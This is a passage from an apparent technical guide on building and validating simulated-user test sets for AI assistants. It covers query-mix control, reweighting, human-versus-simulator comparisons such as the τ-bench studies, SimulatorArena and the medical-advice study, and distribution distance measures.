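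Most of these tests used bare digits, letters or options, but the same problem occurs in written text. Zhao, Du and Wang also had six models write descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call, and specified that 49.5% should be of men. The actual share was 75% for GPT-4o and 3% for Llama 4 Scout. None of these experiments tested a batch of messages to an assistant, in which the model has to keep count while also inventing topics and following a style instruction. A developer who asks for "70 questions and 30 content requests" in one response may get something close, but would have to count them to be sure.

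Further training can improve models' sampling, according to research reviewed in *Sample What You Say* (2026). A developer who only wants a query mix doesn't need a model with such training, since an ordinary program can choose the query types.

### Choosing the type first

*Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool that works this way to generate test questions for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. These systems find relevant documents and give them to a language model to answer from, as the Danish encyclopedia's system does.

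The developer lists categories of question and categories of user, each with a description and an optional probability. For every test item, the program draws one category from each list and picks a document. It inserts the descriptions into a prompt that tells a language model to simulate a user, and the model writes three candidate questions with answers. A filter removes candidates that don't fit the chosen categories or whose answers aren't faithful to the document, and the program keeps one of the rest. One category is a keyword-only search query of fewer than seven words, so the developer can choose what share of the questions are terse.

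*LTRR* (2025) reports DataMorgana settings of 40% short factual questions and 20% each of comparisons, questions about two aspects of a subject, and open-ended questions. Concise and verbose phrasing were set at 25% each. These round numbers look more like design choices than counts of real users. The organisers of a 2025 competition for RAG systems, described in *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), used seven sets of question categories and four kinds of user, aiming for diverse cases of varying difficulty. Neither project set a share for emails, stories or code, because DataMorgana writes only questions.

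The actual mix of queries can differ from the one chosen in advance. If a program picks each query's type at random, with a 70% chance of a question, a batch of 100 will usually contain between 61 and 79 questions. Using a shuffled list of exactly 70 questions and 30 content requests avoids this variation. The simulator may also write the wrong type of query, such as a question about how to write a cover letter when it was assigned a request for one.

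Filtering changes the mix of messages if it rejects a larger share of one type than another. Suppose a batch is 70% questions and 30% content requests, and a filter removes 5% of the questions and 30% of the content requests. The remaining messages are 76% questions. Replacing each rejected message with another of the same type restores the original ratio.

DataMorgana also draws each category independently of the others. If half the messages are set to be terse and half to be open-ended, about a quarter will be both, regardless of how often real users combine the two. This is the evenly spread row in the table above. Filice and colleagues acknowledge that the early version of their tool does not enforce consistency between categories. A developer who knows how often each combination occurs could instead define a single list, such as "terse question", "longer question", "terse content request"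 and "longer content request", and give each item its own probability.

### Sorting messages afterwards

A developer can also let the simulator write messages without specifying their type, classify them, and sample from each type to get the intended mix. The sampling is necessary because an unguided simulator's mix can differ greatly from that of real users. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 questions generated by a model from a university's documents with 322 asked by students. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the generated ones, while the model wrote too many about internships. The gap remained when the sets compared were of equal size, so generating more questions in the same way would not have closed it.

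The scarcest type of message limits the size of the final batch. If only 50 of 1,000 freely written messages are content requests, the largest possible batch with 30% content requests has about 167 messages, and the developer has to throw away the rest.

Mistakes by the classifier can also distort the mix, especially when one type is rare. In a pool of 900 questions and 100 content requests, a classifier that gets 90% of each type right would label 90 of the content requests correctly but also label 90 questions as content requests, so half of the messages with that label would be questions. A batch of 70 messages labeled as questions and 30 labeled as content requests would then contain about 84 questions and 16 content requests.

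Selecting messages for quality also changes the mix. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built a set of a million instructions for training models. They scored generated instructions on seven criteria, including complexity, creativity and technical accuracy, discarded those that met fewer than three, and then kept the highest-scoring ones in each topic. Before any filtering, about 45% of the generated instructions met all seven criteria, compared with about 4% of the real ones the researchers had collected and cleaned. Difficult instructions may be useful for training, but a test set selected this way would contain few messages like "explain compound interest".

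### Checking the mix

Whatever the method, the developer should count how many messages of each type the finished batch contains. The best check is to have a person label the messages without seeing the types the simulator was told to write. In a large batch, labelling a random sample is enough. If the true share is about 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with a sample of 100 and about 4.5 with a sample of 400.

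Anyone counting these requests needs clear definitions. Liu and colleagues, who study how simulated and real users' intents differ, separate creating content from modifying it. In their labelling instructions, "Add a conclusion to this paper" counts as creating content, while proofreading, paraphrasing and translation count as modifying it. A developer who used a broader definition to count real requests would have to use the same one for the simulated batch, or the two ratios would not be comparable.

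If the labels show a mix of 76 to 24 instead of 70 to 30, the developer can add or remove messages or correct the score by calculation.

### Applying results to a new mix

Once a developer has a separate success rate for each type, they can use the weighted-average formula to calculate the score for any other mix without running the assistant again. For example, all the scores for A and B in the first table come from the same four success rates. This method is called reweighting, or post-stratification when the developer sorts results into groups after collecting them and weights each group by its known share.

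*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses the method to correct for difficulty. It had a model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of different people, but the rewriting failed more often for some questions than for others, which could leave too many easy ones. It therefore sorted the original questions into ten groups by how well models did on them, averaged each model's results within each group, and weighted the groups by their original sizes:

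corrected score = sum over groups of (original questions in the group ÷ all original questions) × average success in the group

A developer could use the same formula with the four combinations of type and style as the groups. Jung and colleagues built an interactive version for LMArena that lets users choose which kinds of prompt matter to them, set the weights and watch the ranking change.

Reweighting cannot add information about a type that the test barely covered. The standard error, which measures how much an estimated success rate would typically vary between samples, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of messages. For A's 60% success rate on content requests, it is 8.9 percentage points with 30 messages and 15.5 with 10. The standard error of the overall score combines the types:

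standard error of the score = √(sum over types of share² × p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here, the share is each message type's share of the new mix, and n is the number of messages of that type in the test. Suppose a developer tests A on 90 questions and 10 content requests, then reweights the results to a mix with 60% content requests. The standard error is 9.4 points. It would have been 4.2 if the 100 messages had been in the new mix, so the reweighted test would need nearly five times as many messages to be as precise.

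Even without reweighting, 100 messages are too few to tell whether A or B is better. With 70 questions and 30 content requests, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 5.5 points if their results are independent, more than twice the 2.4-point gap. Giving both assistants the same messages usually reduces this error somewhat, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

Developers often estimate such errors by drawing many new samples from their results and measuring how much the score varies. If they fixed the mix in advance, they should draw from each type separately so that every new sample has the same mix. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for benchmarks assembled from a fixed set of sources. It also considers drawing whole sources at a time, because tasks from one source may share features that make them all easier or harder. Messages that a simulator produces from one template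 could share such features too.

### Unrealistic messages within a type

Reweighting assumes that simulated messages of each type are as hard for the assistant as real ones. Suppose A succeeds on 60% of real content requests but 75% of simulated ones, because the simulator always explains what the email is for. With 70% questions, the simulated test overstates A's score by 4.5 points (0.3 × 15). Reweighting to 40% questions increases the error to 9 points (0.6 × 15). Further testing with the same simulator would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

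Reweighting on style as well often fails to fix this, as the queries that Hussain and Nielbo collected for the Danish encyclopedia illustrate. Only two of the 1,000 synthetic keyword queries were single words, and after reweighting they would have to represent 88 real ones. The synthetic conversational questions included no single-word queries, so reweighting could not correct for their absence.

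A test set could have the right number of one-word queries and still use words that real users never type, because the developer can only reweight features that someone has thought to label.

### MixEval and its successors

*MixEval* (2024) is the best-known attempt to improve a benchmark by matching its questions to real ones. Ni, Xue and colleagues extracted about two million user queries from a large collection of web pages. They matched a sample of these queries with the most similar questions from 18 existing benchmarks, which already had correct answers. This gave them 4,000 questions, from which they also selected 1,000 harder ones.

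The researchers compared the benchmark's model rankings with those from votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the full set and 0.96 for the harder one, where 1 means an identical order. This was about 10 points higher than for the best existing benchmark. Running the benchmark was also much cheaper than collecting votes. Scores were stable across five versions built from different samples of web queries, with an average standard deviation of 0.36 points out of 100.

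The MixEval paper compares MixEval with a test that took the same share of questions from each benchmark but chose the individual questions at random. That test agreed with the votes much less well than MixEval did, and hardly better than a test with equal numbers of questions from every benchmark. Matching the shares therefore achieved little on its own, and most of the improvement came from the choice of individual questions.

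It is less clear that MixEval succeeded because it represented users well. Matching also improved the correlation within individual benchmarks, even though each selection covered a narrower range than the original. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty may partly explain the result. GSM8K, a narrow set of school maths problems, had a correlation of 0.78 with the votes, while BoolQ, whose questions come from real Google searches, had a correlation of only 0.37.

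The votes are also an imperfect standard. Ni and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's users asked more technical questions than people on the wider web. In the later data analysed by Jung and colleagues, more than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, and users still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. MixEval includes only questions with known answers, so it has no requests for emails or stories. It supports matching test questions to real ones, but provides little evidence about the right ratio of questions to content requests.

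Later researchers have stopped relying on a single mix for everyone. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chatbot Arena votes to predict how assistants would rank on any prompt or set of prompts. A developer can use it to rank assistants on their own users' messages without first sorting the messages into types. The researchers also used the predictions to send each prompt to the assistant most likely to do well on it, and the resulting system reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. But the predictions reflect the preferences of the people who voted, which may differ from those of the developer's users.

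### When an unrepresentative mix is better

Some requests are rare but matter a great deal. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with a violent crime, a representative batch of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A developer who wants to know how the assistant handles such requests has to test it on hundreds of them.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the safety report published with the model, gives results for a test set built around cases that the company's existing models handled poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its September 2026 safety overview similarly compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and from people deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers.

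Weighting a test's failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs can sometimes give an estimate for ordinary use. If an assistant fails on 4% of a representative sample of harmful requests, and one message in 10,000 is a harmful request, it fails on about four messages per million. The calculation doesn't work for requests chosen because earlier models failed on them, unless the developer knows how common such difficult cases are among all harmful requests.

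Using equal numbers of each message type is often better for finding weaknesses. With 50 content requests instead of 30, the standard error of A's success rate on them falls from 8.9 to 6.9 points. A developer who wants to know why A writes poor emails might test only emails and vary the length, tone and amount of information one at a time.

To compare scores over time, a developer needs to keep the mix fixed, even after it has gone out of date. If the share of questions in a test rose from 55% to 60% to match a change in use, A's score would rise from 76.5 to 78.0 even if the assistant had not improved. The developer can report one score for the old mix, to measure progress, and another for the current mix, to estimate how well the assistant serves its present users.

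A fixed test also becomes less useful as assistants approach a perfect score. When this happened with an older set of harmful requests, OpenAI said in its GPT-5 system card that it planned to stop publishing results for that set and publish those for a harder one instead. It had introduced the harder set with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and expected lower scores on it. Running the same assistant on both sets before retiring the old one shows how much of the drop comes from the change of test.

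## How results with simulated users compare with results from people

Several studies have tested concurrent validity by having people and simulated users do the same tasks with the same assistant. In most of them, the assistants did better with simulated users than with people.

### People in the customer's place

The study with the most simulators is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. It uses τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark with an imaginary shop and airline. For the study, 451 paid participants in the United States played the customer. They read the instruction that the simulator normally receives, then typed their own messages to the agent, GPT-5.2. The study collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks, and 31 language models also played the customer with the same agent.

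The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models simulating the user, completing up to 77.8%. The standard error of the human figure is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap, although picking the highest of many simulators exaggerates it somewhat.

The customers played by GPT-4o wrote very differently from people:

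| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression, such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or ask for an alternative | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same facts in full sentences, added that it didn't have the order number, and later thanked the agent. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

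"Daiki Johnson 80273" is terse but complete, because the agent had just asked for those details. The 29.0% figure includes both opening messages and replies like this one.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, which they call the User-Sim Index. Four of them concern behaviour:

- **Communication style** includes message length, politeness and punctuation.
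- **Information pattern** includes how much of the customer's text comes in the first two messages and how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains.
- **Clarification** covers questions, pushback, and expressions of certainty or doubt.
- **Error reaction** covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

Each behavioural score is an average over several measures. For each measure, such as the share of polite messages, the formula is:

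similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two values) ÷ (simulated value + human value)

GPT-4o's similarity for politeness is therefore 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. For very short messages, it is about 7.

The fifth comparison concerns task success. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulators, and calculated a calibration error:

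calibration error = sum over levels of (share of tasks in the level × difference between success with the simulator and success with people)

The differences count as positive whichever figure is higher, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out between levels. The sixth comparison is the average difference between the models' and people's answers to a satisfaction survey, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index is the average of the six results:

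index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + 100 × (1 − rating error)) ÷ 6

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0. Comparing the three sets of human conversations with one another gave 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. The simulators were particularly weak on communication style, where the best scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 overall, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

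The simulator with the higher index can be the worse choice for a developer who wants an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3 because its messages were so unlike human ones, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a much better index, 73.5, but its calibration error was twice as large, 0.172, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would suit this developer better. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting behaviour, task success and ratings separately.

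The behavioural scores are also approximate, because they rely largely on word lists and patterns. The word "instead" can count as a change of approach even if the customer is asking for a different colour. The error reaction score counts emotional or accusatory words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

The researchers tried to improve one simulator, GPT-5-mini, with a more detailed prompt that instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share of messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error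 rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tried only one such prompt on one model, so a better prompt might still work.

### Satisfaction ratings

Developers sometimes ask a simulated user to rate the assistant as well as talk to it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations that people had rated, and its ratings were usually higher. It rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

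People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is inevitable because customers can't see the shop's database and may be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid. The finding that simulators inflate success therefore applies to success as τ-bench defines it, which may not match customer satisfaction.

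### Users in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer τ-bench tasks but a more varied group of people. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The instructions left out τ-bench's names and personality descriptions, so neither people nor simulators were told to act in a particular manner.

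Before involving people, they tested how much the choice of simulator affected the agent's success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking fell in between. A developer who changed simulators could mistake this difference of nearly nine points for an improvement in the agent.

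For the comparison with people, GPT-4o also played the simulated customer. Its messages averaged 13.4 words, within the range of averages for the human groups (11.2 to 14.8), so checking average length alone would not have revealed a problem. But 39.2% of its messages contained polite expressions, compared with 19.9% of people's, and it asked questions roughly twice as often as people did.

The agent succeeded in 50.0% of conversations with simulated customers and 45.2% of those with people in the United States. This overall difference is modest, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

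Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five simulated runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated scores. A task that failed all five times may have done so by chance, and would tend to do better in new runs, even with the same simulator. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks according to the average across all their simulators.

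### Groups of users and the effect of limiting politeness

The simulator represented some groups better than others. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table shows the agent's success with each group and the calibration error in percentage points. The last column shows how the error changed when the researchers told the simulator to be less polite. A negative number means the error fell.

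| Group | Success | Calibration error | Change with less politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 | +2.4 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 | −4.9 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 | −5.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 | −2.6 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | −6.2 |
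| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | −4.2 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | +1.0 |

The simulated success rate of 50.0% nearly matched the rate for speakers of Standard American English but was more than ten points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between the two dialect groups remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Race and dialect coincided in the sample, so wording alone may not explain the gap. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

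The instruction about politeness told the simulator to use expressions such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. With it, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to the rate with people in the United States, and calibration improved for several of the groups the simulator had represented worst. This is evidence that adding a short style instruction to the prompt can bring simulated results closer to those from people.

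However, the evidence is weak. With 18 tasks and five runs of each, the fall amounts to three conversations out of 90. Eleven tasks changed difficulty level, but some would probably have changed even if the researchers had rerun the original prompt. Calibration also got worse for speakers of Standard American English as a whole and for Nigerians, so no single level of politeness suited everyone.

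Giving the simulator a name and city from a particular country lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria.

### Tutoring and document writing

SimulatorArena compares ratings from human and simulated conversations across several assistants. After each of the 909 human conversations described earlier, the participant rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then rated the assistants in the simulated conversations by the same criteria. Dou and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings.

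They did this for individual conversations, for 27 groups of conversations and for the nine assistants as a whole. Each group combined one assistant with one level of maths difficulty or one type of document.

| Style information in the simulator's prompt | Maths: conversations | Maths: groups | Maths: assistants | Documents: conversations | Documents: groups | Documents: assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
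| None | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Range of message lengths | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Interaction habits | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for groups, where the best profile reached 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents. They conclude that simulators with profiles are a practical substitute for human evaluation, at less than 3% of the cost.

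A developer choosing between assistants needs to know how they rank. In maths, the simulator without any style information put the nine assistants in almost the same order as people did, although its messages were nearly six times too long. A simulator can therefore rank assistants well without writing like a person. Adding a length range made the messages more realistic but did not improve the ranking. With only nine assistants, a few changes of place can account for the differences in how closely the simulated rankings matched the human one, so the results don't show that realistic length makes the ranking worse.

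For documents, none of the simulators ranked the assistants much as people did. But people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to rank them by. The other two, both small Phi-3 models, scored 7.45 and 5.92. The ordinary correlation between simulated and human ratings, which takes account of the size of the differences, was at least 0.86 for every simulator, largely because of these two. These simulators can identify a clearly worse assistant but may be little help in choosing between several good ones.

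The low correlations for individual conversations partly reflect differences between people. When two participants worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, they gave different ratings 78.5% of the time. GPT-4o's ratings also add some error. Even on the real conversations, they correlated with human ratings at 0.83 for maths groups and 0.89 for document groups.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that ratings from its trained simulators agree more closely with SimulatorArena's human ratings than ratings from prompted simulators do.

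### Medical advice

A real user can receive a correct answer and fail to use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a relevant condition and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

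When the assistants received the full description, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same assistants did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group's result.

Some users never gave the assistants all the relevant information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete account of the problem, and in seven of those the user later added symptoms. But the assistants mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, so many people must have received a useful suggestion and left it out of their answer.

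Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients. The assistants got better results with simulated patients than with people, and the results varied less. The two sets of results were only weakly correlated. A test that stops at the assistant's reply would also miss some of the human failures.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar problem when simulated users answered questions with an assistant's help. The simulator did not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations brought its results closer to people's.

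### Which way the error goes

Many prompted simulators make tests too easy by supplying details early, understanding the assistant's replies and sticking to the task. The effect of supplying details early is clearest in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), which found good agreement between results with simulated users and results with people. The study asked participants to think of a product they had bought on Amazon. An assistant talked to them and then had to pick that product from a list of 15. Across three assistants, the success rate was 40.9% with people and 42.0% with simulated users.

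This simulator started with a general request and became more specific as the conversation went on. When Dai and colleagues removed this gradual change, each assistant's combined score for accuracy and speed rose by roughly 20% to 30%. How closely the simulated results matched those from people therefore depended heavily on how quickly the simulator's requests became specific.

Forced terseness can push the error the other way, as when a terse simulated customer in RealUserSim didn't specify which two bookings to cancel.

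A simulator can also lower an agent's scores by playing the user badly, so a lower success rate does not prove that the simulator is realistic. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent did worse with four specialised simulators, including UserLM-8b, than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, and the simulators' low scores on the index support that explanation.

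Conversations with simulated users can fail for different reasons than conversations with people, even when the success rates are similar. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who relied on the simulated conversations might concentrate on the agent's own mistakes and neglect its ability to prevent or correct users' misunderstandings.

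Simulators can also push back more often than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies at the same point in WildChat conversations. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the assistant had challenged their position, and 8.2% did so after it had endorsed their position. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

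That simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 49% of incorrect challenges and 21% of correct ones, while real users disputed 24% and 19%. It would therefore correct an assistant's mistakes more often than people do, which could make a test easier even though the simulated user seems more difficult. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators reacted to being challenged or endorsed much as real users did, so the error depends on the model.

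None of these studies varied how artificial users' messages looked while keeping their content the same, so they do not show whether assistants behave differently when they recognise a simulated user.

### Whether rankings survive

A simulator's errors can change the ranking only if they differ between assistants. For assistants A and B:

A's simulated lead = A's real lead + (error in A's score − error in B's score)

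An error is positive if the simulated score is too high. In practice, errors could easily differ between assistants. For example, a simulator that provides every detail unprompted probably gives more help to an assistant that seldom asks questions than to one that would have asked for the details anyway.

The two τ-bench studies can't test this, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated some of the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the simulators ranked in roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But this result compares simulators, and the researchers collected no new human conversations for it.

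Dai and colleagues tested three assistants with both simulated users and people. The averages for the two groups agree well, but the results for individual assistants don't. The figures for Qwen3.5-9B below follow from the published averages.

| Assistant | Success with people | Success with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 29% | about 42% |

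GPT-5.4 ranked first with people but last with simulated users. With people, it led Qwen3.5-9B by about 21 points. The simulator lowered GPT-5.4's score by 13.5 points and raised Qwen3.5-9B's by about 12.5, so GPT-5.4 trailed by about 5 points. These errors nearly cancel in the average because they run in opposite directions.

The reversal may be due to chance, because the researchers assigned only 25 people to each assistant and the standard error of GPT-5.4's human score is more than 11 points. Although the averages agree closely, the study is too small to show whether the simulator ranks assistants correctly.

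SimulatorArena provides better evidence and suggests that simulated users reproduce large differences between assistants more reliably than small ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. If two assistants perform similarly, the human sample has to be large enough to tell them apart.

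### Paid participants and real customers

Most of the people in these studies were also role-playing. Participants in the τ-bench studies had no faulty air purifier and lost nothing if the agent refused a refund. The researchers gave them the facts of the case in writing and told them not to invent others. These instructions determined much of the content of their messages, although the style was human.

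This could make participants look worse or better at the task than real customers. A participant may misread the script and ask to exchange the wrong item, which the item's owner would be unlikely to do. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on users may be of this kind, and the 63.6% success rate in the larger study may be too low for the same reason. But real customers may not have their order number to hand, change their minds, or leave after one unhelpful reply.

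Researchers also select for diligence. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether participants had followed their instructions and answered the survey responsibly, and kept only the conversations that passed. Dou and colleagues recruited workers who had completed at least 1,000 online tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. Careless and distracted users are probably rarer in these samples than among the public.

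Some studies used tasks closer to people's real needs. SimulatorArena's participants chose their own maths problem or writing topic, and those in the shopping study described something they had bought, though they no longer needed to find it. Huang's comparison includes people who came to the chatbot with their own requests, but it covers only their next message and leaves out everyone who stopped replying. A stronger test would give customers with real orders the same choice of assistants as the simulators had, and record who gave up as well as who succeeded.

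## How to measure whether simulated queries resemble real ones

Checking content validity takes less work than comparing test results from people and simulators, because a developer needs only a log of real messages and a batch of simulated ones. But the check has to cover the whole batch, because messages that each look convincing can together form a set that no group of real users would write.

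### Why single messages reveal so little

A judge who rates simulated messages one at a time can approve every message in an unrealistic batch. Plenty of people write messages like "explain compound interest", so the judge has no reason to think a machine wrote it, or to reject any of the next 99 messages if they are just as curt. But the batch as a whole is unrealistic, because in the logs described earlier, terse users always appear alongside people who paste in essays, say hello first or write several careful sentences.

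Liu and colleagues make this objection to the usual way of checking simulators, in which a person or a language model reads one dialogue at a time and rates how realistic it seems. They add that the developer can't tell from a single rating what to fix.

The same problem occurs outside chat. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict what 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do, including watching, liking, buying and complaining. The real users differed clearly from one another, but their simulated versions overlapped and drifted towards what the researchers call a "positive average person". *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports a similar result for surveys. Simulated "twins" of real respondents reached 87.7% of a human benchmark for accuracy, but their answers varied much less than people's did.

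### Total variation distance

The simplest measure for a whole set is total variation distance. The developer sorts real and simulated messages into the same categories, finds the difference between the two shares in each category, ignores the sign, adds the differences up and halves the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over categories of |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of real messages in category x, and Q(x) is the share of simulated ones. The table gives an invented example.

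| Length | Real | Simulated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 40% | 95% | 0.55 |
| Medium | 40% | 5% | 0.35 |
| Long | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 1.10, so the distance is 0.55. To match the real mix, the developer would have to replace 55 terse messages in every 100 simulated ones with 35 medium and 20 long ones. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means the two sets have no category in common.

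Even with a distance this large, the length of a single message is weak evidence of whether it is simulated. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of real and simulated messages and can use only length to tell them apart. The best strategy is to call every terse message simulated and every other message real, which is right 77.5% of the time. But almost 30% of the messages the judge calls simulated would be real.

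Small distances can arise by chance. Two random samples of 100 messages from a real population with the shares in the table would typically be about 0.08 apart. More categories or smaller samples would increase this distance, so a developer should split the real messages in two and measure the distance between the halves before drawing conclusions about the simulator.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of categories, so replacing a long message with a terse one counts the same as replacing it with a medium one. For quantities such as word counts, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of values into the other. For example, three real messages might have 2, 10 and 30 words, and three simulated ones 13, 14 and 15. Both sets average 14 words, but pairing them from shortest to longest gives gaps of 11, 4 and 15. The distance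 is the average gap, 10 words.

### Missing and invented behaviour

A simulator can go wrong by leaving out things that real users do or by doing things that real users don't. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can help to separate these faults, because it gives different results depending on which set comes first:

forward KL(P‖Q) = sum over categories of P(x) × log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

backward KL(Q‖P) = sum over categories of Q(x) × log(Q(x) ÷ P(x))

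Forward divergence weights each category by how common it is among real users, so a large value reveals missing behaviour, which is common among real users but rare in the simulation. Backward divergence weights each category by how common it is in the simulation, so a large value reveals invented behaviour, which the simulator produces often but real users rarely do.

In the example above, the forward divergence is infinite because a fifth of real messages are long and the simulator writes none, so the formula divides by zero. The backward divergence is 0.72 (using natural logarithms). If, out of every 100 simulated messages, 94 were terse and one was long, the forward divergence would be 1.09 and the backward divergence 0.67. Researchers usually avoid infinite results by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every category.

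The pattern reverses when simulated users do something that real users rarely do. If 30% of simulated conversations end with effusive thanks, compared with 1% of real ones, the backward divergence is 0.78 and the forward divergence is 0.31.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence combines both kinds of error in one number. It compares each set with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ × (P + Q)

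The result is always finite, because M includes every category that either set includes. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0 to about 0.69, and the example in the table scores 0.20. You can't tell from this number alone whether the simulator omits kinds of queries that real users send or adds kinds that they don't.

### Realsim

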